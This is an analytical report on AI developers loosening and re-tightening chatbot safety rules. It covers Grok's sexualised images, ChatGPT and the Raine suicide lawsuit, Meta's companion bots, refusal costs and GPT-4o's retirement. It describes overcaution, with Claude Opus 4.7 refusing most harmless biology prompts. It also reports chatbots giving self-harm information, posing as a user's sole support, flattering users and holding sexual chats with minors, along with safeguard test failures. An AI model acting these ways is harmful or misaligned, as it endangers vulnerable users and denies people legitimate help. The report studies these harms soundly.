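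xAI also told the court that strict safeguards had been in place since January 20, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). The second Reuters test came a week after that date. On March 9, the Dutch organization Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real person into a sexualized video, as PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) describes. One success can't show how often the safeguards failed, but it does show that they had gaps almost two months after xAI said they were working.

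### Why the harm came so fast

Using the editor took no skill. A user typed a few words under someone's photo, and until January 9 the editor was free, unlike most other apps of this kind. Grok also responded quickly. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of people asking Grok to verify posts on X, found a median wait of 59 seconds for its text replies. When X displayed a correction from its volunteer fact-checkers on one of those posts, the correction appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

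The public replies also showed other users how to use the feature. Each picture appeared in a thread next to the request that had produced it, so any reader could copy the wording, and many evidently did. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 different users, too many to be a small group of obsessives. By January 4, the request had become a joke format that people used on men as well as women.

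Much of this looks like induced demand, meaning extra requests made because people learn that a kind of content is now allowed. Grok had been undressing women in publicly posted images since at least May, apparently without anything on this scale. The editor made it easier in late December, but the 14-fold jump is measured from Musk's posts, when the main change was that more people knew about it. Musk isn't to blame for the whole jump, since the trend was already growing when he joined in and X's users may have had more spare time over the New Year holiday. But he owned the company and had a huge audience, so by posting his picture he also signaled that the practice was acceptable.

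Grok posted its fake pictures on X under the victims' own photos, where their followers were likely to see them. Someone who makes a fake picture with a private app still has to find people to show it to. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of 1,625 abusive requests from January 7, found that 72 percent were about women.

The antisemitic posts spread in a similar way, although they were only text. Grok read hostile users' posts before it answered, and xAI had instructed it to match their tone. Musk said it had been too compliant with users' prompts. Its replies were public, so people could see what worked and try it themselves. The "MechaHitler" meme became so widespread that Grok 4 later found it on the web.

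A private text chat is just as easy to use and its answers arrive just as fast, but no one else sees them. Other users have to hear about a harmful answer somewhere else before they can try to get one like it. Harm is also harder to notice. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself under her own post knows at once that something is wrong, and so do her followers, but someone who gets a harmful answer in a private chat may have wanted it or may not recognize it as harmful.

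Grok's private app, which had similar permissions, suggests that harm is harder for outsiders to detect when the images aren't public. The app kept producing sexualized images after the public account had mostly stopped, but outsiders learned of this only because people investigated. Reporters had to run their own tests, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The estimates of 1.8 and 3.0 million cover only images that Grok posted publicly on X, and there is no comparable count for the app.

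## ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots: harm that took months to surface

Grok's worst output appeared in public threads, where anyone could count it. ChatGPT and Meta's companion chatbots talk to people in private, so there is less evidence about them, and it took much longer to surface. Meta decided in February 2024 to restrict its companions less than its staff had proposed, and OpenAI rewrote its rules for conversations about suicide in May of that year. Outsiders did not learn how badly some of these conversations had gone until the spring and summer of 2025.

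### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

OpenAI's first public guidelines for ChatGPT date from July 2022. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that the company updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, and published them in February 2023. If a user asked for inappropriate content, the model was to "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" Such content included self-harm, defined as "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm."

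That wording clearly covers a request for an essay praising suicide, but it less clearly covers a user who writes that they want to die, because that user is describing a feeling and may not be asking for content. Lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, read the rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. If the rule covered only requests for content, OpenAI removed less protection in 2024 than the lawyers allege.

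On May 8, 2024, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first Model Spec, which treated the two situations separately. The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm," and in OpenAI's example it refused a user who asked about ways to die. If a user was in distress, the model was supposed to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It "should not change or quit the conversation." OpenAI's examples of bad replies included one that changed the subject and one that did little more than pass on a hotline number.

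The next version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), came out on February 12 and kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm word for word. It added that the model should always advise immediate help for a user in imminent danger. It also slightly strengthened the instruction to stay in the conversation, changing "should not" to "should never."

Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that the February version also introduced a list of disallowed content that left out self-harm. The family's lawyers call this a removal, which is fair compared with the 2022 list, but the May 2024 version had no such list. A summary of their case, *News Alert* (2025), goes further and wrongly describes the ban on encouragement as downgraded to advice to "take care in risky situations," when the ban was still there.

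The important change to the rules on self-harm came in May 2024, and the February revision did little to them. The May change is a mixed case because OpenAI replaced one safety behavior, refusal, with two others, support and referral to help. It still counts as a loosening if the old rule would have ended conversations that the new one told the model to continue.

### What the Raine family alleges

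Adam Raine was 16 when he died on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mainly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. In October, their lawyers at Edelson PC filed the *First Amended Complaint*, in which the parents now allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on purpose to keep users engaged. According to Ostrovsky, this allegation changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

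The family says ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice, and offered to help him write a farewell note. Their lawyers say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but that the company never stopped a conversation.

They also describe use rising from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. *News Alert* adds that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent in January to 11 percent in March and 17 percent in April. The lawyers call this a tenfold increase, which is right for the share, but the number of such messages would have grown far more. If "a few dozen" means 36, the number rose from about one every two days to 51 a day.

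The moderation flags give a much lower count, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Fifty-one messages a day would be about 360 a week, so the lawyers must have counted many messages that OpenAI's software did not flag. The figure of 300 may be a peak, because they write elsewhere in the complaint that Adam sent over 300 messages "in a single day." By both counts, he was talking about self-harm far more often by the spring, but the size of the increase depends on which messages are counted as being about self-harm.

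### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, saying its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* notes. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

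The argument about misuse is weak because OpenAI plainly expected suicidal users to ask about methods. Its own Model Spec includes such a request as an example. Adam's earlier history matters more. The complaint itself quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which makes it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, though a chatbot can still make things worse for someone already at risk.

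The 100 referrals are compatible with the family's account, because a model can recommend a crisis line in one reply and give dangerous information in another. The family's lawyers counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, so even if every referral came with a mention, there was only about one referral for every dozen mentions.

### Whether the rule change caused the harm

Adam's history alone can't show what the rule change did to users in general. It is also a poor test of how the change affected him, because he began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the May 2024 change and there is no earlier period under the old rule to compare with.

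The February revision came in the middle of his use, but the timing doesn't fit well with the revision being the cause. The lawyers write that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January. OpenAI also said in the February document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, so the new text may have taken some time to affect the model he was using. His use may have increased from January to April partly because he was getting worse. A teenager in a deepening crisis would probably talk about it more often even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

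OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, five days after publishing the first Model Spec. In the complaint, the lawyers blame the model's memory of personal details, its humanlike style and its tendency to agree with users. They also blame its safety review, which they say OpenAI cut to one week. Any of these could have deepened Adam's attachment to ChatGPT even under the old rules.

The wording of the rules is also hard to blame for the worst replies. If the complaint quotes those replies accurately, they broke the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, which was in force throughout. The training failed to make the model follow the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as guidance for researchers and AI trainers, so the Spec's wording influences the model only indirectly.

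Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, made a better argument to Ostrovsky, that an instruction to keep the conversation going contradicts an instruction not to enable self-harm. The two aren't contradictory in principle, since human counselors follow both every day. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, so a rule that keeps a suicidal user talking would bring more conversations to the point where the safeguards fail.

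Test results give this some support. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on OpenAI's single-prompt test for requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent on a multi-turn test. The prompts in the second test may also have been harder, so conversation length might not explain the whole drop.

Returning to flat refusals would also carry risk. In an interview with Fortune (2025), the health researcher Ateev Mehrotra criticized chatbots because they mostly "put it right back on the person" by recommending a hotline and doing nothing more. Someone who has told a chatbot what they have told nobody else may take a refusal as a rejection, or look for answers on a website with no safeguards. No one has measured how often either happens.

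The May 2024 change may well have contributed to harm by prolonging conversations that the model couldn't handle safely. The evidence doesn't establish that this happened to Adam Raine or show how often it happened to others. The February revision probably had little effect.

### How many users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users, so the same rate would mean about 1.35 million people a week. The estimate shows how many people a change to these rules could affect, but not how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

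*News Alert* cites a more alarming estimate from Altman, who said in an interview after the lawsuit that 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. But roughly 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and about a ninth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, so around 1,500 of those who die would be users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The estimate is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths.

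Researchers have since tested how chatbots respond when a suicidal user turns down help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many times a user could decline help before a chatbot stopped recommending a person or service outside the conversation. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined help up to ten times with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

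All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and they did so in their first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal (it continued through an average of 0.01), while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten (an average of 9.94). Eight of the 17 stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

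Nepal and colleagues tested an older and a newer version of each of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in every case. The average for the two OpenAI models fell by about half. The table below also shows how often each version asked whether the user was safe, and those results give a rather different impression.

| | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about safety |
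|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 54.7% to 26.0% | 89.5% to 82.6% | 97.4% to 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 66.0% to 20.7% | 94.5% to 78.1% | 97.0% to 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 99.3% to 89.3% | 99.9% to 99.6% | 2.0% to 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 0% to 0% | 20.4% to 12.2% | 97.2% to 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | 0% to 0% | 13.0% to 2.6% | 90.7% to 100% |

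The two right-hand columns cover only replies to a refusal. The newer models recommended outside help less often, but four of the five asked about safety slightly more often than before, and the fifth hardly changed. Gemini repeated its referral almost every time but rarely asked whether the user was in danger. The percentages for the Claude models are based on only one or two replies per conversation, because the script moved on as soon as a chatbot stopped recommending help.

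The decline isn't evidence that developers deliberately loosened the models. The researchers couldn't tell why the newer versions persisted less, and no company announced such a change. They also tested the models through the API without a system prompt, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and repeating the same hotline number ten times may annoy the user. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2 percent included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it.

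The chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80), which is a less ambiguous warning sign. The Raine family describes the same behavior developing over months. The audit can't show whether this behavior leads to harm, because its conversations were short and involved no real people, but it suggests that counting referrals in the first reply misses much of what matters.

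### Meta's companion chatbots

Meta released its AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities, in early 2024. Much of what is known about the decisions behind them comes from internal documents that New Mexico obtained for a lawsuit against the company. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the documents, which became public on January 26, 2026.

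In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that portrayed minors, and the company's global safety head agreed that staff should push to block them. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

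The documents include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teens and to stop adults from having romantic interactions with companions that portrayed minors. Meta pointed to these instructions and accused the state of cherry-picking.

This decision was looser than the safety staff wanted, but it wasn't quite a loosening, because the product was new and had no established restrictions to weaken. The effect on users would be much the same, since they got a chatbot without safeguards that people inside the company had asked for.

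In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. That August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot guidelines. Horwitz reported for Reuters that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. Under the guidelines, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." They did forbid describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay and describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, according to *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025).

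Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*. A simple mistake seems unlikely, because four groups or officials had approved the document, and the employees' messages from early 2024 described a similar line, allowing romance but forbidding explicit sex. The guidelines defined acceptable responses, not ideal ones, so they don't show how often the chatbots wrote such things to children.

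At the New Mexico trial, an expert witness for the state presented results of Meta's own tests from a report dated June 6, 2025, nearly a year after Meta had opened its tool for creating custom chatbots to the wider public. Meta's product had failed 66.8 percent of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent on a category covering sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 percent on suicide and self-harm, according to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. The testers were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the rates in ordinary conversations were presumably much lower, but the safeguards stopped fewer than half of these attempts.

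Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, a few days before the documents became public. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that the company described the suspension as temporary, until new parental controls were ready. According to the employees' messages, Zuckerberg had turned down such controls almost two years earlier. There is still no public count of how many minors had sexual or romantic conversations with the chatbots, or how many of them were harmed.

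### Why it took so long

Detection lag is the time between when a developer loosens a model's safety behaviors and when people other than the affected users learn of the resulting harm. For Meta, the table also shows when outsiders learned about the rules and the decision behind them.

| Decision | What came to light | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first Model Spec, May 2024 | The Raine lawsuit | August 2025 | 15.5 months |
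| OpenAI's revision, February 2025 | The Raine lawsuit | August 2025 | 6.5 months |
| Meta's meeting, February 2024 | Sexual roleplay with users of all ages | April 2025 | 14 months |
| Meta's meeting, February 2024 | The written guidelines | August 2025 | 18 months |
| Meta's meeting, February 2024 | The record of the meeting | January 2026 | 23 months |

These figures are approximate. The Raine complaint mentions earlier news reports of users who had suicidal thoughts after long conversations with ChatGPT, so the lag for OpenAI may be shorter. The rows for OpenAI also depend on the unproven assumption that its rule changes contributed to the harm. Even so, outsiders noticed the problems with Grok far sooner, within hours or days.

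The most obvious reason for the delay is that conversations with chatbots are private. Adam's parents found his only when they searched his devices after his death, and their lawyers say that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. They then took four and a half months to file the lawsuit. A child who has a sexual conversation with a chatbot may be too ashamed to mention it.

The harm also built up slowly. Over several months, ChatGPT went from helping with homework to discussing suicide, and many of the individual replies would have looked kind or harmless on their own. Someone would have had to read a long stretch of the conversation to recognize the problem.

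Statistics can't easily reveal such harm either, because the affected users are few compared with everyone else. If a change to ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5 percent, about 75 more people would die each week, or nearly 4,000 a year, but the worldwide total would rise by only about half a percent. National suicide rates often move by more than that from year to year. Researchers would need data on who used the chatbot and how, which only the company has.

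The companies had evidence before the public did. OpenAI's software was flagging Adam's messages by December 2024, eight months before the lawsuit, though the complaint doesn't show that any employee read them. Meta's test results took eight months to become public. They came out through a trial in a case that New Mexico had filed in December 2023, before the companions existed. OpenAI submitted Adam's transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only a small part of them secret. After the first case became public, others followed, including three lawsuits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

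Part of the delay was avoidable. Anyone with an account could have tested whether Meta's companions would start a sexual roleplay with a user who claimed to be 13, and journalists found out by trying it, without waiting for a victim to come forward. A test for what happened to Adam Raine is much harder to design because it would have to simulate months of conversation with someone whose condition is getting worse.

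## What it costs to tighten again

When harm takes months to surface, users spend those months getting used to the looser model. Tightening it then has drawbacks for both the developer and its users. Engineers need hours to change a filter setting and far longer if they have to retrain the model. Some users leave because the model refuses them more often, and others lose something they had come to rely on. The new limits may also block harmless requests.

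Tightening a model's safety behaviors does not remove outputs already in circulation. xAI's restrictions of January 2026 did not affect pictures that people had already saved. The New York Times counted 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, so each day of delay added about 200,000 more.

### How many users leave after a refusal

It is hard to measure how many users a company loses by refusing their requests, because people who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the reply. A simple comparison of refused and answered users can therefore exaggerate the loss. Users refused by Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely than answered users to send another message, but the best estimate is that the refusal itself caused only about 3 points of that gap.

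The ideal test would be to refuse requests at random, but the company would then have to answer some dangerous requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this by using refusals that already vary by chance. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in the next. In one log, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a synopsis of a cartoon in which one character hypnotizes another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once, and the request can't explain the difference.

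Kireyev applied this idea to two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He kept only conversations whose opening message got at least a slightly raised score from OpenAI's moderation software. An AI judge then marked whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and he measured whether the user sent another message.

Exact duplicates are too rare to support a study, so Kireyev trained a statistical model on the wording and risk score of the opening messages to predict how likely each refused user would have been to continue if the AI had answered. In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the prediction was 29.3 percent. The user left, which counts as 0, so the difference is −0.293. The method averages these differences over all refused conversations, then corrects the average for the statistical model's errors on answered conversations. For example, the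 one user who got the cartoon synopsis also left, despite a predicted 37.1 percent chance of continuing. That suggests the predictions were a little high, so the correction makes the estimated loss smaller.

Across 36,410 conversations with this version of GPT-4 Turbo, refusals lowered the share of users who continued by 13.4 percentage points. About 36 to 41 percent of users who got an answer continued, so a refusal drove away roughly a third of those who would otherwise have stayed.

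Kireyev examined 15 models in 19 combinations of model and log, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued. The reductions ranged from 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The table gives the nine precise estimates from WildChat, which has one set of conversations from general traffic and another that deliberately includes more risky prompts.

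| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Risky | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Risky | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Risky | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | General | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Risky | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | General | −1.0 | No (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | Risky | −4.9 | No (−11.5 to +1.8) |
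| GPT-4.1 mini | Risky | −0.2 | No (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Risky | +8.2 | No (−5.9 to +22.2) |

The results that are indistinguishable from zero differ a lot in how large the true effect could be. The effect for GPT-4.1 mini is almost certainly tiny, but a loss of 11 points is still consistent with the data for GPT-4o mini on the risky conversations.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's users didn't enjoy being refused, despite the positive estimate. Of all their follow-up messages, 41 percent were blank, which made the model try again. Of those with text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request. So a user who keeps going after a refusal may be trying to get past it, and a developer that looks only at continued use could mistake this for satisfaction. People are much harsher on refusals when they judge answers than when they decide whether to leave. Kireyev cites an analysis of about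 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, in which ethical refusals cut a model's chance of winning from 36 to 8 percent.

These numbers are a rough guide at best to what tightening would cost a company today. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and both logs come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products. The study also tracks users only within a single conversation, so someone who leaves angry and cancels a subscription counts the same as someone who comes back an hour later.

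Still, the estimates suggest that few users would leave if the new refusals are rare. If a tightening makes a chatbot refuse an extra 1 percent of a million conversations, a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in the share of users who continue would mean that 300 to 1,700 of those 10,000 users leave. The length of a refusal may also matter. On the November version of GPT-4 Turbo, the share who continued fell by 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, though the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of requests.

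Developers can use the method on existing logs to estimate the effects of tightening again, and it costs about 30 cents per thousand conversations. It works poorly on models that refuse very predictably, because too few of their replies depend on chance.

### Refusing too much

A model may refuse much more than it needs to after its developer tightens it. Weidener and colleagues ran their 141 biology prompts five times on each of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. A third of the prompts were harmless requests about human proteins, such as designing a protein that binds to EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. The rest were similar requests about proteins from dangerous organisms. The most sensitive group, which the researchers call dual-use, involved toxins and the most tightly controlled pathogens.

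| Share of replies that were refusals | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none went the other way. Twenty-one of the 23 were harmless.

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes dual-use prompts from harmless ones by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its refusal rate on the dual-use prompts. A perfect model would score 1. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, so their scores were 0.667 and 0.234. The researchers call this change a regression in calibration rather than a safety improvement.

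The first half of that verdict is right, but the second is slightly overstated. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and all 15 extra prompts written so that any model should refuse them, so Opus 4.7 could not score higher on either set. Opus 4.7's stricter limits might have stopped people who disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

It also isn't clear that Anthropic was reversing anything. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, and there is no sign of an earlier loosening that Opus 4.7 undid. The comparison still shows how many harmless requests a stricter release can block. The researchers tested the service as customers receive it, so the change could be in a filter or in the model. Customers couldn't do much about the refusals, since Opus 4.7 refused at least 83 percent of the harmless requests under every system prompt in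 the researchers' smaller test.

Some other models refuse dangerous requests while blocking fewer harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 percent of the dual-use prompts and 3.0 percent of the harmless ones. A cautious developer might still consider nearly a fifth of dual-use prompts far too many to let through.

### Taking away something people rely on

Losing a model behavior that someone has used every day for a year can be much worse than the small annoyance of a refusal in a log of strangers' conversations.

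The streaming platform Twitch avoided this problem by acting quickly. On December 13, 2023, it began allowing drawn, animated and sculpted nudity on labeled streams. It withdrew the permission two days later, and its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that AI-made images could be hard to tell from photographs. Some artists were disappointed, but nobody had had time to build a livelihood or a relationship that depended on the rule, and Twitch had no model to retrain.

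Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, had a much harder time when it removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Many paying users had come to see the roleplay as part of a relationship. Their companions began deflecting messages that would have received warm replies a week earlier. Users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 switch back to the older version.

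That cutoff date was a sensible compromise in one respect, because it spared existing users and kept new ones from forming the same attachment. But if the behavior was harmful, Luka had restored it for the people most dependent on it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which critics had called almost sycophantically agreeable, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours and brought the model back for paying subscribers. Because OpenAI was replacing a whole model rather than tightening one safety behavior, users' protests reflect everything they lost with it.

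Users lost different things when GPT-4o was removed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. In 402 of them (27 percent), users expressed attachment to it, for example as a companion. Others had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around it, and one called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

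*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. But nearly three-quarters of the posts counted contained no sign of attachment, so the count doesn't support this as a general explanation. Neither source shows how common either reaction was among ChatGPT's users, because the people who join a protest are the ones who care most.

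OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, and that it had changed the personality of newer models in response to the complaints. With 900 million weekly users, that is at most 900,000 people. But only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who had access to it. ChatGPT had about 50 million consumer subscribers, and up to 1.8 percent of them may have been using GPT-4o daily.

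Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It had given about two weeks' notice, and developers could still use the model through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The notice probably helped people rebuild their work routines, but it is much less use to someone losing a companion.

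Users' attachment to a model can also make a necessary change harder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that people may fight the removal of a model that responds well to their emotions. If that emotional appeal makes the model risky, some of the users most at risk will campaign to keep it.

### Stopping before launch

OpenAI's adult mode, which the company shelved in March 2026, shows what a developer loses when it abandons a planned loosening before it reaches users. Altman had announced the feature on X in October 2025 without warning his staff. The Next Web reports that OpenAI first planned to launch it in December and then in the first quarter of 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company's well-being advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January, but OpenAI told the board that it would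 go ahead.

Keeping minors out was one of the main difficulties. OpenAI planned to rely on software that estimates a user's age, but at one point the software classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million of them could have passed the check. Even if only one in twenty of those had looked for erotica, that would be 600,000 minors a week. Some reports instead give an error rate of about 10 percent for all users, which is less informative because it also counts adults classified as minors, a much less harmful mistake.

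OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then have shut out more adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the company replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but they don't make the error rate acceptable for this purpose. In the week of the announcement, the investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), so the problem wasn't hard to foresee.

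Training was the other obstacle. OpenAI had taught its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it hard to make them write it reliably. When the engineers trained the models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. Tightening through training could also affect more than intended, since a model trained to stop writing erotica might become worse at discussing sexual health. The jump in Opus 4.7's refusals is consistent with this, if it was caused by training and not a filter.

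When OpenAI abandoned adult mode, it gave up about five months of work and suffered some embarrassment. Part of that work was still useful because the company needs to estimate ages for its stricter teen mode. People who had looked forward to adult mode were disappointed, but nobody lost an AI companion, and there were no explicit conversations for a court to examine later.

OpenAI gave up some possible growth. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase revenue, and he announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Investors thought the gain too small for the risk. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw the decision first as a pure business matter, like OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora in the same week. If he is right,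 a company with more to gain from erotica might have launched it with the same age checks. The case is good evidence that a company gives up little by stopping early, but weaker evidence that companies will stop whenever tests go badly.

### What makes reversal cheap or expensive

The longer looser behavior is available, the more of a chance people have to rely on it. Twitch's users had two days, and GPT-4o's had about 15 months before the first attempt to remove it. But delay can also make removal easier. OpenAI's second attempt came six months after the first and succeeded because most people had moved to newer models and the company had tried to give those models some of the warmth users missed. A developer that has to withdraw something popular can ease the change by offering a decent substitute first. If the behavior is seriously dangerous, though, the developer can't wait six months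 to remove it.

Tightening a model again mostly harms the small group of users who are attached to it. A company that looks at total use may conclude that a withdrawal went smoothly even if it devastated a few thousand people. Kireyev's method would miss this harm too, because it averages over users, most of whom have no relationship with the model. The attached users may also be the ones a developer should be most careful not to upset suddenly, since some turned to the chatbot because they were lonely or in distress.

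How hard it is to tighten again also depends on which part of the system the developer changed. Retraining is slower than restoring a filter setting, and it can have side effects that are hard to predict, as the work on adult mode did. A developer that isn't sure about a loosening should therefore put it in a filter, a system prompt or a separate mode if it can, rather than train it into the main model.

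## How users, advertisers, courts and governments respond

Developers often tighten a model's safety behaviors because people outside the company pressure them. Users complain early, but few stop using the model. Advertisers can react within a day and governments can block a service within two weeks, while investigations and lawsuits take months or years.

### What users say and what they do

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 65 percent of US adults said that technology companies should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, and 71 percent said the same about extremely violent content.

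Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, surveyed about 2,500 Americans on what they would do with particular posts, such as one denying the Holocaust. Most chose to remove harmful falsehoods. Respondents were more willing to act when the consequences were severe or the person had posted falsehoods before, and less willing to suspend an account than to delete a post. Republicans were consistently less willing to do either than Democrats or independents.

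People seem to want less done about ordinary abuse. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with posts that were rude, intolerant or threatening. Demand for moderation varied with the severity of the post but was limited overall. A poll question about "extremely violent content" makes people think of the worst cases, so general polls probably overstate how much they would remove in practice.

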